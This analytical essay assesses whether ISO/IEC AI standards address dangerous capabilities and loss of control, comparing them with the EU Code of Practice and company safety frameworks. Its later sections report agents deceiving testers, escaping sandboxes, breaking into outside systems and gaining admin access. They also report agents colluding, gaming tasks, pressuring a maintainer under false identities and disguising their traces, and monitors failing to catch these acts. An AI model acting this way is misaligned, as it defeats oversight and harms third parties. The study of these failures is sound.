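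In a WTO dispute over a law on biological testing, ISO/IEC 42001's wording on misuse would give the exporting country some basis for arguing that the standard is relevant, but would do little to prove that it is an effective substitute for the test.

### Who audits the auditors

Certification depends on a chain of organisations. For example, Schellman, a private certification body, audited Anthropic and issued its 42001 certificate (Anthropic, 2025). The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) had accredited Schellman, meaning it had checked Schellman's competence to do such audits. ANAB belongs to ANSI, which also runs SC 42's secretariat.

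Each organisation in the chain mostly checks the one below it. ANAB examines how Schellman audits, Schellman examines how Anthropic manages its AI, and only Anthropic has to examine the models. A certifier's accreditation is still worth looking for, because firms can sell certificates without it. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, advises companies to use a certifier registered with their national accreditation body.

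ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because this is a new certification market. The contents list in the official preview shows what it covers:

- conflicts of interest;
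- auditors' technical competence, and how they demonstrate it;
- the use of outside auditors and technical experts;
- how long an audit should take, with worked examples;
- what a certificate should contain;
- surveillance after certification, and suspending or withdrawing a certificate.

Accreditation bodies can use 42006 to judge certifiers, according to the abstract in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006*. This should make it harder for certifiers to send unqualified auditors or rush audits. But several prominent companies, including Anthropic, got their first certificates before 42006 was published. Better auditors also can't add requirements to 42001. If a developer's risk criteria are lax but properly documented, even an auditor who is an expert in biological risks would have few grounds for refusing the certificate.

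The developer also chooses and pays its certifier, who would like to be hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of a similar arrangement on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became more truthful and the factories cut their pollution. AI certifiers may be much more honest than the Gujarat auditors were, but they face a similar incentive, and their judgements about management are harder to recheck than a reading from a chimney.

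### Which AI companies have certificates

Certificates mostly cover services that companies sell to businesses:

- Anthropic got its certificate in January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to do so. Its announcement refers to "our AI management system" without naming any models. Anthropic also lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products.
- Google has certificates for Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. The same page points out that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".
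- Microsoft has one for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Microsoft also announced certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot in July 2025, with Mastermind as the certifier.
- OpenAI does not list 42001. Neither OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, nor OpenAI's *Trust Portal* mentions it, though both list security and privacy standards. This does not prove that OpenAI has no 42001 certificate.

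Business software companies have certificates too. ServiceNow states unusually clearly that its certificate is "limited to" the management system supporting ServiceNow AI, including tools that use other companies' models. Oracle, whose American company is certified, says it took an active part in developing the standard.

Microsoft's case shows why the scope matters. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* notes that Azure AI Foundry Models includes models made by OpenAI. A customer can therefore use an OpenAI model through a certified service, although OpenAI lists no certificate of its own. Microsoft's certificate concerns how Microsoft runs that service, so it is not evidence about how OpenAI trained the model or tested it for dangerous capabilities.

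A clean audit has the same limitation. When an independent auditor recertified Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026, it found no breaches of the standard and suggested no improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. The audit covered areas such as governance, risk assessment, data management, human oversight and suppliers. Its result gives customers some reassurance about how Microsoft handles data and oversees suppliers, but tells them almost nothing about whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack.

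EY CertifyPoint, which certified Google's quality management system under the older standard ISO 9001, states that the certificate does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization", citing the limits of sampling. Auditors of AI management systems also sample records, so the same caution should apply to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

### Do management standards improve results?

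ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on harm. The best evidence comes from older management standards, and some of it is encouraging.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it regulated a company's processes without setting a maximum level of harm. They combined certification companies' records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

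So a process standard can reduce harm, even if the company sets most of its own targets. The study also found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek a certificate, so the certificate was informative for that reason too.

Other research on workplace safety is less encouraging. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001. The adopters became more likely to report no injuries eligible for workers' compensation, but there was no evidence that their total injury costs fell. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so any safety benefit would be a by-product. Robson and colleagues (2007) reviewed studies of workplace safety management systems and found mostly favourable results, but considered the evidence too weak to recommend for or against such systems.

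The research on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is also mixed but leans positive. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed more than 3,700 American facilities and found that joining the ISO 14001 programme improved compliance with government regulations. Barla (2007) followed 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec and found much less benefit. Certification modestly reduced one kind of water pollution, but it did not reduce the mills' discharge of suspended solids or the amount of waste water. Boiral and colleagues (2018) reviewed 94 studies in *Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001* and found that most of them reported benefits.

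Companies choose whether to get certified, which makes all of these studies hard to interpret. A factory that hires a good new manager may seek a certificate and cut its pollution in the same year, without the certificate causing the cut. The better studies include corrections for this, but they can't rule it out.

### How far this applies to catastrophic risk

Ordinary workplace injuries are close to an ideal problem for a management system because they happen often enough to count and their causes are usually familiar. If a factory puts a guard on a saw, it will know within a year or two whether fewer people are cutting their hands. A management system helps by making the company look at the numbers and respond.

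A developer gets no such feedback on whether its precautions against a biological attack are working. It might see no attacks for ten years because its safeguards are excellent, or because nobody competent has tried. Researchers would also struggle to tell whether certification helps. If they compared equal groups of certified and uncertified companies, they would need roughly 350 accidents among the uncertified companies alone to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, which is far too many to wait for when the accidents are catastrophes.

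A good record on small accidents can be misleading about the risk of large ones. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. In 2007 an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for a sign that it was managing the danger of fires and explosions acceptably. The number of people who slip or strain their backs is a poor measure of the condition of equipment that contains flammable liquid. Similarly, an AI developer could reduce customer complaints and biased answers every year while its models became better at helping with weapons.

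Some of the benefits should still carry over. Catastrophic accidents often involve ordinary failures, such as a missed warning or a safeguard that nobody maintained. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to give people clear responsibilities, control changes and correct recurring faults, which would make such failures less likely. The standard also permits, but does not require, a developer to count near misses, such as times when outside testers get past its filters, and respond to them as a factory would respond to injuries.

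A 20% reduction would be a good result for hand injuries and worth the paperwork. It would be a much weaker reason to let a certificate replace tests for dangerous capabilities, even if the same figure somehow held for catastrophes, because four-fifths of the risk would remain. Making the certificate compulsory could also make it a weaker sign of safety. Under OHSAS 18001, a certificate was informative partly because safer companies chose to get one. If every developer needed one to sell its models, careless developers would get one too.

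## Does ISO/IEC 23894 make a developer look for dangerous capabilities?

ISO/IEC 23894 does not require developers to look for dangerous capabilities, because it contains only guidance. That guidance covers how to look for risks without naming particular ones. It could help a developer already worried about biological weapons manage that risk in an orderly way, but a developer that had never thought of them could follow it in good faith and never test for that risk.

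SC 42 published ISO/IEC 23894 in February 2023 as a companion to ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, which an organisation can apply to anything from exchange rates to floods. The official preview, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), shows that SC 42 copied the clause structure of ISO 31000 and added advice on AI to some parts. For three of the eight general principles, the entry reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". A developer therefore needs both documents, and much of the method comes from ISO 31000.

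### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a risk can be a positive or a negative deviation from them. According to a note in the preview, some other standards, such as those concerned with safety, treat risk only as potential harm, and this difference "can often cause confusion".

According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), the medical device standard ISO 14971 defines risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

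Suppose a company wants to launch a new insulin pump before a rival does. Under ISO 31000, managers can weigh the chance of winning the market against the chance that a software fault delivers a fatal overdose, because both count as risks. Under ISO 14971, only the overdose is a risk, and the company has to estimate how likely and how harmful it would be.

A frontier developer racing a competitor is in much the same position as the pump maker. The introduction to ISO/IEC 23894 gives the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value". That purpose suits a retailer deciding whether to buy a chatbot, but it is an odd starting point for a decision about pathogens.

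### From scope to review

The process is in clause 6 of 23894. Standards Australia (2023) adopted the standard unchanged under the same title, and its catalogue entry lists the headings. Together with the description by Ziosi and colleagues, these give the following steps:

- Scope, context and criteria. The developer decides what it is assessing and how it will judge the results. It should consider how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, including good ones, and how several risks might combine.
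- Identification. It looks for assets and their value, sources of risk, possible events, existing controls and consequences.
- Analysis. It estimates how likely each risk is and how serious the consequences would be.
- Evaluation. It compares the estimate with its criteria. Under ISO 31000 it can then do nothing further, keep its existing controls, analyse the risk more or consider treating it.
- Treatment. It removes the source of the risk, makes the harm less likely or limits the damage. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, it treats the risk again.
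- Review. It monitors the results, keeps records and reports on them.

None of these steps specifies risks that every developer must examine. Ziosi and colleagues found that risk management standards generally give procedures for finding risks instead of a list of risks to examine.

The annexes to 23894 come closest to listing what a developer should look for. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* describes a method of identifying risks by examining AI-related objectives and sources of risk. Annex A lists eleven objectives, including fairness, privacy, robustness, safety and security. Annex B lists seven sources of risk: a complex environment, a lack of transparency, the level of automation, machine learning, hardware, the system's life cycle and the readiness of the technology.

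Most of these sources suggest a system that fails, such as a camera that misreads a road sign in fog. A model that gives a terrorist correct instructions for growing a pathogen hasn't failed in this sense, because the user got what they wanted. A developer could list this problem under "safety", but the headings wouldn't prompt the developer to look for it.

Some of the advice in the preview is more helpful. It says organisations should set up ways to spot emerging risks, uses and actors. It also says developers should track how people use their systems, take their own internal use into account, and consider AI guidelines from regulators, civil society and industry associations. A developer that properly considered those guidelines in 2026 would come across biological weapons almost immediately, since nearly every guideline on frontier AI discusses them.

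This makes 23894 better than its headings suggest. But the developer would learn about the hazard from the other guidelines. If it read only those on fairness and privacy, nothing in the process would show that it had missed the hazard.

### A biological weapon under ISO/IEC 23894

Suppose a developer wants to release a newly trained model in six weeks, and its staff follow ISO/IEC 23894. They list "helps a novice make a biological weapon" as a risk because one of them has read other companies' safety frameworks. Without that person, the team might have assessed only bias, privacy and outages, and the first chance to correct the omission would have been the review.

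The company next needs a risk criterion. According to the preview, the governing body defines the overall "risk appetite" and leaves managers to identify, assess and treat individual risks. The board might decide that any meaningful help to a novice is unacceptable, or that such help is acceptable as long as competitors' models give as much. Either would be a risk criterion, but the second would permit more help whenever a competitor recklessly released a more dangerous model.

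Then the staff estimate the likelihood. They have no record of past attacks, and according to the preview, historical information about AI can be limited. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends using several complementary techniques for uncertain events, as Ziosi and colleagues note. The staff could pay for a laboratory study with novices, or interview two biologists, hold a workshop and rate the attack "very unlikely". The advice in ISO 31000 to use the best available information favours the study, but with six weeks left, somebody will probably argue that the workshop provides the best information available.

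Suppose they choose the workshop. On a typical risk grid, a "catastrophic" but "very unlikely" harm might rate as "medium". The developer adds a filter for questions about pathogens, managers accept the remaining risk, and the model goes on sale without anyone outside the company having tested it.

A good risk manager would object to much of this, and the guidance would support those objections. But careful and careless developers could both say they follow ISO/IEC 23894, and no certificate exists to tell them apart.

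### The same risk under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts led the drafting for the European Commission, and the chairs assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. This probably helped them be specific, whereas SC 42 was writing for any organisation that develops or uses AI.

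| Question | ISO/IEC 23894 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have to consider biological weapons? | Only if its own process identifies them | Always |
| Who decides what is acceptable? | The developer | The developer, but it must justify its criteria and add a safety margin |
| Must it test the model? | It chooses its own techniques | Yes, using methods that are at least state of the art |
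| Do outsiders test the model? | The developer decides | Yes, with two exceptions |
| What if the risk is too high? | It chooses a treatment | It cannot proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Who outside the company sees the assessment? | The developer decides | The EU's AI Office |

The two documents differ most on risk identification. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The biological risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", so the developer in the example would have to consider the novice even if no one on its safety team raised the possibility. Signatories must also search for risks that aren't on the list, so the Code is at least as open-ended as 23894.

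The developer then writes scenarios for how an attack might happen, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The Code allows estimates in words such as "moderate", so the developer could still use the crude grid. But a workshop would no longer be enough, because the developer must also have people with expertise in the relevant field test the model.

For biological weapons, the developer must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of the model's capabilities, with at least one tier higher than the model has reached. The developer also estimates when one of its models will reach the next tier. A board could still choose lax tiers, but it would have to explain why those tiers keep the risk acceptable, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework.

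Outside evaluators must test the model unless it is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't find any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the developer repeats the whole process until every identified risk is acceptable. ISO 31000 also recommends further treatment when the remaining risk is too high. The Code goes further by committing the developer not to develop, release or use the model in the meantime, and to restrict, withdraw or recall it if necessary.

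The Code has weaknesses too. A company can decline to sign it and comply with the AI Act some other way. The Code also lets developers set the acceptable level of risk, so two signatories could reach different decisions about the same model. Under the Code, though, a regulator would know about both decisions and could question them.

A signatory could not use ISO/IEC 23894 to avoid much of this work. A recital in the Code lets signatories rely on international standards only "to the extent they cover the provisions of this Chapter". 23894 could help with assigning responsibilities, consulting people and keeping records, but it would not replace the mandatory list of risks, the outside testing or the commitment to stop.

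### What company frameworks do better, and worse

The developers' own frontier safety frameworks are a less demanding comparison than the Code, since companies wrote most of them voluntarily. Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and two ISO texts on product safety. They studied documents, so their findings cover what the companies promised, not what the companies did.

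The frameworks covered dangerous capabilities much better. They named hazards such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and they set thresholds that led to further tests or stronger safeguards. Microsoft, for instance, looked first for early signs of a dangerous capability and ran a deeper assessment if it found any. Meta used its thresholds to decide whether to stop development, withhold a model, or release it.

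Some frameworks also provided for outside testing, which risk management standards rarely include. A few covered the reporting of serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor 23894 explicitly addresses. The frameworks also included safeguards designed for this technology, such as filters against misuse and releasing a model in stages. The researchers concluded that the standards were too abstract for frontier AI, predated general-purpose models and changed too slowly to keep up.

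The standards did better than the companies' frameworks on reasoning. Under ISO's approach, a company should be able to explain its criteria and connect them to the likelihood and severity of harm. The frameworks seldom did either. Anthropic, one of the most explicit companies, explained that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. A reader couldn't tell whether a company's second tier for cyberattacks represented as much danger as its second tier for biology. Companies that used several kinds of test often didn't make clear how they combined the results.

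A fixed list of hazards also goes out of date. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, notes that OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, when its latest public model was GPT-4. Later models showed signs of scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals), which the framework had not covered. The open-ended search that 23894 recommends would be useful alongside a list, but it would be a poor replacement.

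### What a number would add

Other dangerous industries often express their criteria as numbers. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of aviation, which limits failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to fewer than one per billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

A numerical limit on biological misuse might work as follows. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people a year seriously try to make a dangerous pathogen and that one in 1,000 succeeds without AI. If a new model raised the success rate to three in 1,000, it would add 0.1 successful attempts a year, or one every ten years. If the developer had set its limit at one extra success every thousand years, the added risk would be a hundred times the limit.

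A model's marginal risk is the increase in risk over what would exist without the model, and OpenAI's framework is explicitly about this kind of risk. A threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" is a rough proxy for it, but doesn't show how many attacks the developer is prepared to accept.

But nobody knows any of the numbers in the example. Aviation engineers can test parts until they break, and airlines fly enough hours to expose a very bad estimate. An AI developer has neither kind of evidence, and a precise limit could make its guesses look like measurements. Publishing a rough range would still be useful, because a critic who thought 500 people would try could redo the calculation with that number.

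ISO/IEC 23894 encourages developers to consider the likelihood and severity of a risk, which is a strength. But it does not set a limit on acceptable risk, and a company can follow the guidance by describing both in words, without numbers.

### Would it have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal testing. The reported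 reasons concerned the model's behaviour, not any ability to help with weapons.

ISO/IEC 23894 would not have required OpenAI to shelve the model. The guidance would have supported the decision, since OpenAI looked for problems, compared its findings with its own criteria and acted on the result. But it would have supported a release just as well if OpenAI's board had been willing to accept more deception, perhaps with extra monitoring. Under ISO 31000, missing the October launch was also a negative deviation from OpenAI's objectives, which managers could have weighed against the deception.

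OpenAI had made a very different decision earlier the same month. On 3 September, after strengthening its safeguards, it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that such a model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

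The two decisions may be consistent. A developer can try to block harmful requests from users, but it is harder to build safeguards around a model that deceives the people testing it. Still, someone who knew only that a company followed ISO/IEC 23894 could not have predicted either decision.

The Code of Practice would have constrained OpenAI more. Signatories must consider misalignment with human intent and a tendency to deceive as possible sources of systemic risk. If OpenAI had judged the resulting risk unacceptable, the Code would have prohibited it from going ahead. But OpenAI would still have decided how much risk was acceptable, and a company willing to accept more might have released the same model.

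### Can a profile fill the gap?

Defenders of ISO/IEC 23894 can reply that a general standard shouldn't try to name every hazard, since a supplement, which risk specialists call a profile, can do so for the organisations that need it. The best-known profile for frontier developers is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They published the first version in November 2023, only nine months after 23894.

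The Berkeley profile adapts both 23894 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for companies that develop the largest models. It recommends that they:

- identify foreseeable misuse, and consider whether the model could have catastrophic effects;
- use red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, to search for dangerous capabilities;
- set limits in advance on the risks they will not accept;
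- check the results before deciding whether to continue developing or deploying the model.

If the staff in the earlier example had used the profile, biological misuse would have been on their list from the start. In 2024, NIST published a similar profile for applying its own framework to generative AI, and the twelve risks it lists include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So the general process can accommodate dangerous capabilities without much difficulty. Ziosi and colleagues call proposals of this kind "valuable blueprints", but think these often leave the relationship between the standards and the companies' frameworks implicit.

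This rebuts the claim that 23894 is useless for frontier AI, but it doesn't make 23894 an adequate benchmark by itself. A developer can follow the standard without using the Berkeley profile, which is also voluntary. If a government's rules cited only ISO/IEC 23894, they would cover the general process but none of Berkeley's additions.

ISO and IEC could instead write a separate standard for dangerous capabilities. Pistillo argues that companies word their thresholds too loosely, since reasonable people could interpret a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon differently. He proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs before it can do the dangerous thing. In biology, one such skill might be working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. The Frontier Model Forum could first build agreement among developers,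 and a body such as SC 42 could then turn that agreement into a standard for companies to cite in their frameworks.

Such a list would give developers specific capabilities to test for and make it easier to compare companies' thresholds. It would also need regular updates, as Pistillo accepts, and SC 42's procedures are slow. The Berkeley researchers can revise their profile whenever they like, which may suit a list of capabilities that models are about to gain better than SC 42's process does.

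## Do the standards deal with loss of control?

ISO and IEC have done more on controlling AI systems than on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Several of their documents describe how people should be able to watch a system, interrupt it and take over. The two organisations have done much less on systems that give a false account of what they are doing or pursue their assigned task in unauthorised ways, and frontier models did both during tests in the summer of 2026.

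Five pieces of work come closest to the subject. Their status is from ISO's project list of June 2026.

| Document | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Published in 2022; amendment on generative AI in draft | Definitions |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published in 2024 | Mostly guidance on controllability |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | Information on functional safety |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, three parts | Committee drafts | Requirements, guidance and examples on functional safety |
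| ISO/IEC 42105 | Final draft, one vote from publication | Guidance on human oversight |

### Watching, interrupting and taking over

ISO/IEC 22989 defines controllability as the property that lets a person or another external agent intervene in how an AI system functions. It defines autonomy more narrowly than everyday usage does. An autonomous system can change its own goals or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Under this definition, an agent that works unattended for a week on a task somebody gave it is highly automated, but not necessarily autonomous.

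TS 8200 builds on these terms. Its official preview, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), contains all the definitions and the basic account of control. For a warehouse robot, this would work roughly as follows:

- The designers divide the robot's operation into states, such as parked, driving and lifting, and work out which are safe.
- The robot shows its current state to a controller, who is an authorised person or another external agent.
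- The controller compares what the robot is doing with what it should be doing.
- If the two differ, the controller uses a control point, such as a switch, to move the robot into another state.
- One controller can hand over to another, as when a worker takes over from navigation software.

According to ISO/IEC, a system is controllable if it can represent its state to a controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. If it cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, it is in an "out of control state". The causes ISO/IEC lists include lost communications, limited resources, security problems and "system defection", which probably means a defect rather than the system resisting control.

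TS 8200 also covers the cost of intervening, uncertainty during a handover, and ways to test whether the controls work. By its own description it is primarily guidance, but its table of contents lists a clause on requirements, which includes a part on systems that continue to learn.

ISO/IEC 42105 extends TS 8200 to human oversight, according to the scope in ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It too contains only guidance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists it among documents that could help companies comply with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Under that article, the people overseeing a high-risk system should understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and be able to override or stop it. The European draft on the same subject contains requirements as well as guidance, according to CEN/CENELEC's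 *AI trustworthiness framework*.

### When the system's account is wrong

A warehouse robot's report that it is parked comes from a sensor on its wheels, whereas an AI agent's report that it is "running the tests" is text from the same model that is doing the work. The controller can also check the agent's commands, but there may be thousands of them, and the same command can be a harmless exercise or a crime depending on who owns the target computer.

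TS 8200 recommends that qualified people be able to observe each state of a system by technical means, such as logs and debugging tools. A careful developer could follow this recommendation with monitoring that does not depend on the model's own reports. But none of the document's 31 definitions, and no heading in its contents list, concerns a system that misreports its state.

TS 8200 has a similar gap on authorisation. It defines a controller as someone with authority over the system, but has no term for the limits of the system's own authority. If an agent breaks into a stranger's database to finish its assignment, the closest description in the standard is a mismatch between actual and expected output. That is broad enough to include the break-in, but it helps only if the controller notices.

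One of the definitions is surprisingly strict because a note to it classes uncertain states as unsafe. A controller who does not know what the system is doing should therefore not assume that it is safe. Applied literally, the note would class many frontier agents as unsafe for much of the time they are working. A clause that prohibited developers from running systems in unsafe states would then be very demanding, and perhaps unworkable.

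### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, disclosed that models had acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had reduced the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Agents that were supposed to work separately also found ways to exchange messages and cooperate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". The company concluded that the agents had cheated to score well, persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and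 adopted one another's goals.

At AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

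Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents, one from January, in which its models had been told that they had no internet access but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It concluded that they had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It found no attempt to conceal evidence in these four cases.

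AISI and Anthropic both warn against drawing strong conclusions from the incidents. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour is outside its tests, and Anthropic thinks it unlikely in ordinary use. Results for newer models are mixed. Anthropic's later models took harmful actions less often in a reconstruction, but AISI (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

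### Were these systems out of control?

AISI's agents met only half of the definition of loss of control. They acted outside human direction for about three days, but AISI could readily have stopped them at any time, and it shut down every run within an hour of the first alert. Under TS 8200, they were therefore in an unsafe state but not an "out of control state".

The failure was in observation, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The alert came from its general network security. TS 8200 makes observation a condition of controllability, so a tester who took it seriously should have asked how anyone would know if an agent had left the exercise.

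OpenAI's case fits the document less well. Its security team responded to the first signs of trouble in early July by blocking a known route, removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the affected service. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders handling the July response did not know how extensively the agents had communicated with each other.

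Later that month, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. TS 8200 defines a control point as part of the system's interface and lists switches and functions among its examples. A robot does not normally tamper with its emergency switch, but an agent that can administer the machines around it might be able to disable a software switch. The developer would therefore have to protect the control points from the system itself.

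The agents also took direction from each other. In one exchange, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task and paused, but another agent told it to go ahead. The second agent was not a controller under TS 8200 because nobody had authorised it, but that definition does not prevent a model from following instructions from an agent that isn't a controller.

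The best evidence on misreporting comes from Anthropic's tests of its own monitors. One kind of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A system could therefore report its state to a controller, as TS 8200 calls for, and the controller could believe a false report. TS 8200 could usefully require checking the reported state against records that the model cannot influence.

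ISO/IEC 22989's definition of autonomy, which covers systems that can change their own goals or intended domain of use, is also hard to apply. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued goals beyond the exercises they were given, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task, so they had apparently not changed their goals. They had arguably changed their intended domain of use by moving from a simulated network to the real internet, but a developer could dispute that. A government that applied its strictest rules only to systems meeting this definition could end up arguing about whether these models qualified.

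Human oversight at this scale also differs from a worker watching a robot. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. TS 8200 allows this because it doesn't require the controller to be human. The people in charge would still need a way to tell when the AI reviewer was wrong.

### Why a target failure rate is hard to set

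Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. A light curtain, for example, should stop a metal press when a hand crosses the beam. The main standard, IEC 61508, has four levels of reliability for protective functions. At the third level, a function in frequent or continuous use must have a dangerous failure rate below one in 10 million hours, or about one in 1,140 years.

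Engineers can reach such figures because they know how often relays and sensors wear out and can install two of each. If two sensors each fail once in every thousand times they are needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail about once in a million times.

This arithmetic works for random hardware failures, but software fails because of mistakes in specifying or writing it. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies on disciplined development, with stricter methods at higher levels, instead of a measured failure rate.

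Machine learning fits neither approach well. India adopted TR 5469 unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) acknowledges that it is hard to explain why a machine-learned function behaves as it does, or to guarantee its performance. The verification problems it covers include the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and unpredictability. If a system continues to learn, its behaviour also drifts away from what the engineers tested.

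A developer might instead try to measure the failure rate directly. A tester who sees no failures needs about 30 million hours of operation to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 10 million hours. A single press would need more than 3,400 years to accumulate those hours, but 10,000 copies of an AI agent could do it in about four months.

The larger problem is that the test tasks have to resemble real use. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in half of all impossible tasks and never does so otherwise. The measured failure rate will be 5% if a tenth of the test tasks are impossible, and 0.05% if one in a thousand is. Each rate is accurate for its own test, but neither predicts how often the agent will exceed its authority when a customer gives it a different mix of tasks.

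The incidents suggest that failures cluster in this way. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. At AISI, an error in some of the instructions made agents think they could not solve the task within its limits, though agents also misbehaved in some runs without this error. AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 is therefore a poor estimate of how often the same models would misbehave elsewhere.

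A developer also cannot assume that AI agents will fail independently, because agents, unlike relays, can learn from one another. OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries, and at AISI later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

### A barrier the system cannot argue with

TR 5469 suggests using a conventional safety function to keep an AI system within safe limits, which is a more promising idea for frontier AI. For example, a robot arm might use a neural network to plan its movements, while a simple circuit cuts the power if the arm leaves its marked area. The circuit works the same way regardless of the network's goal or whether its explanation is honest.

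AISI similarly concluded that good containment should not rely on a model to stay within its boundaries. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

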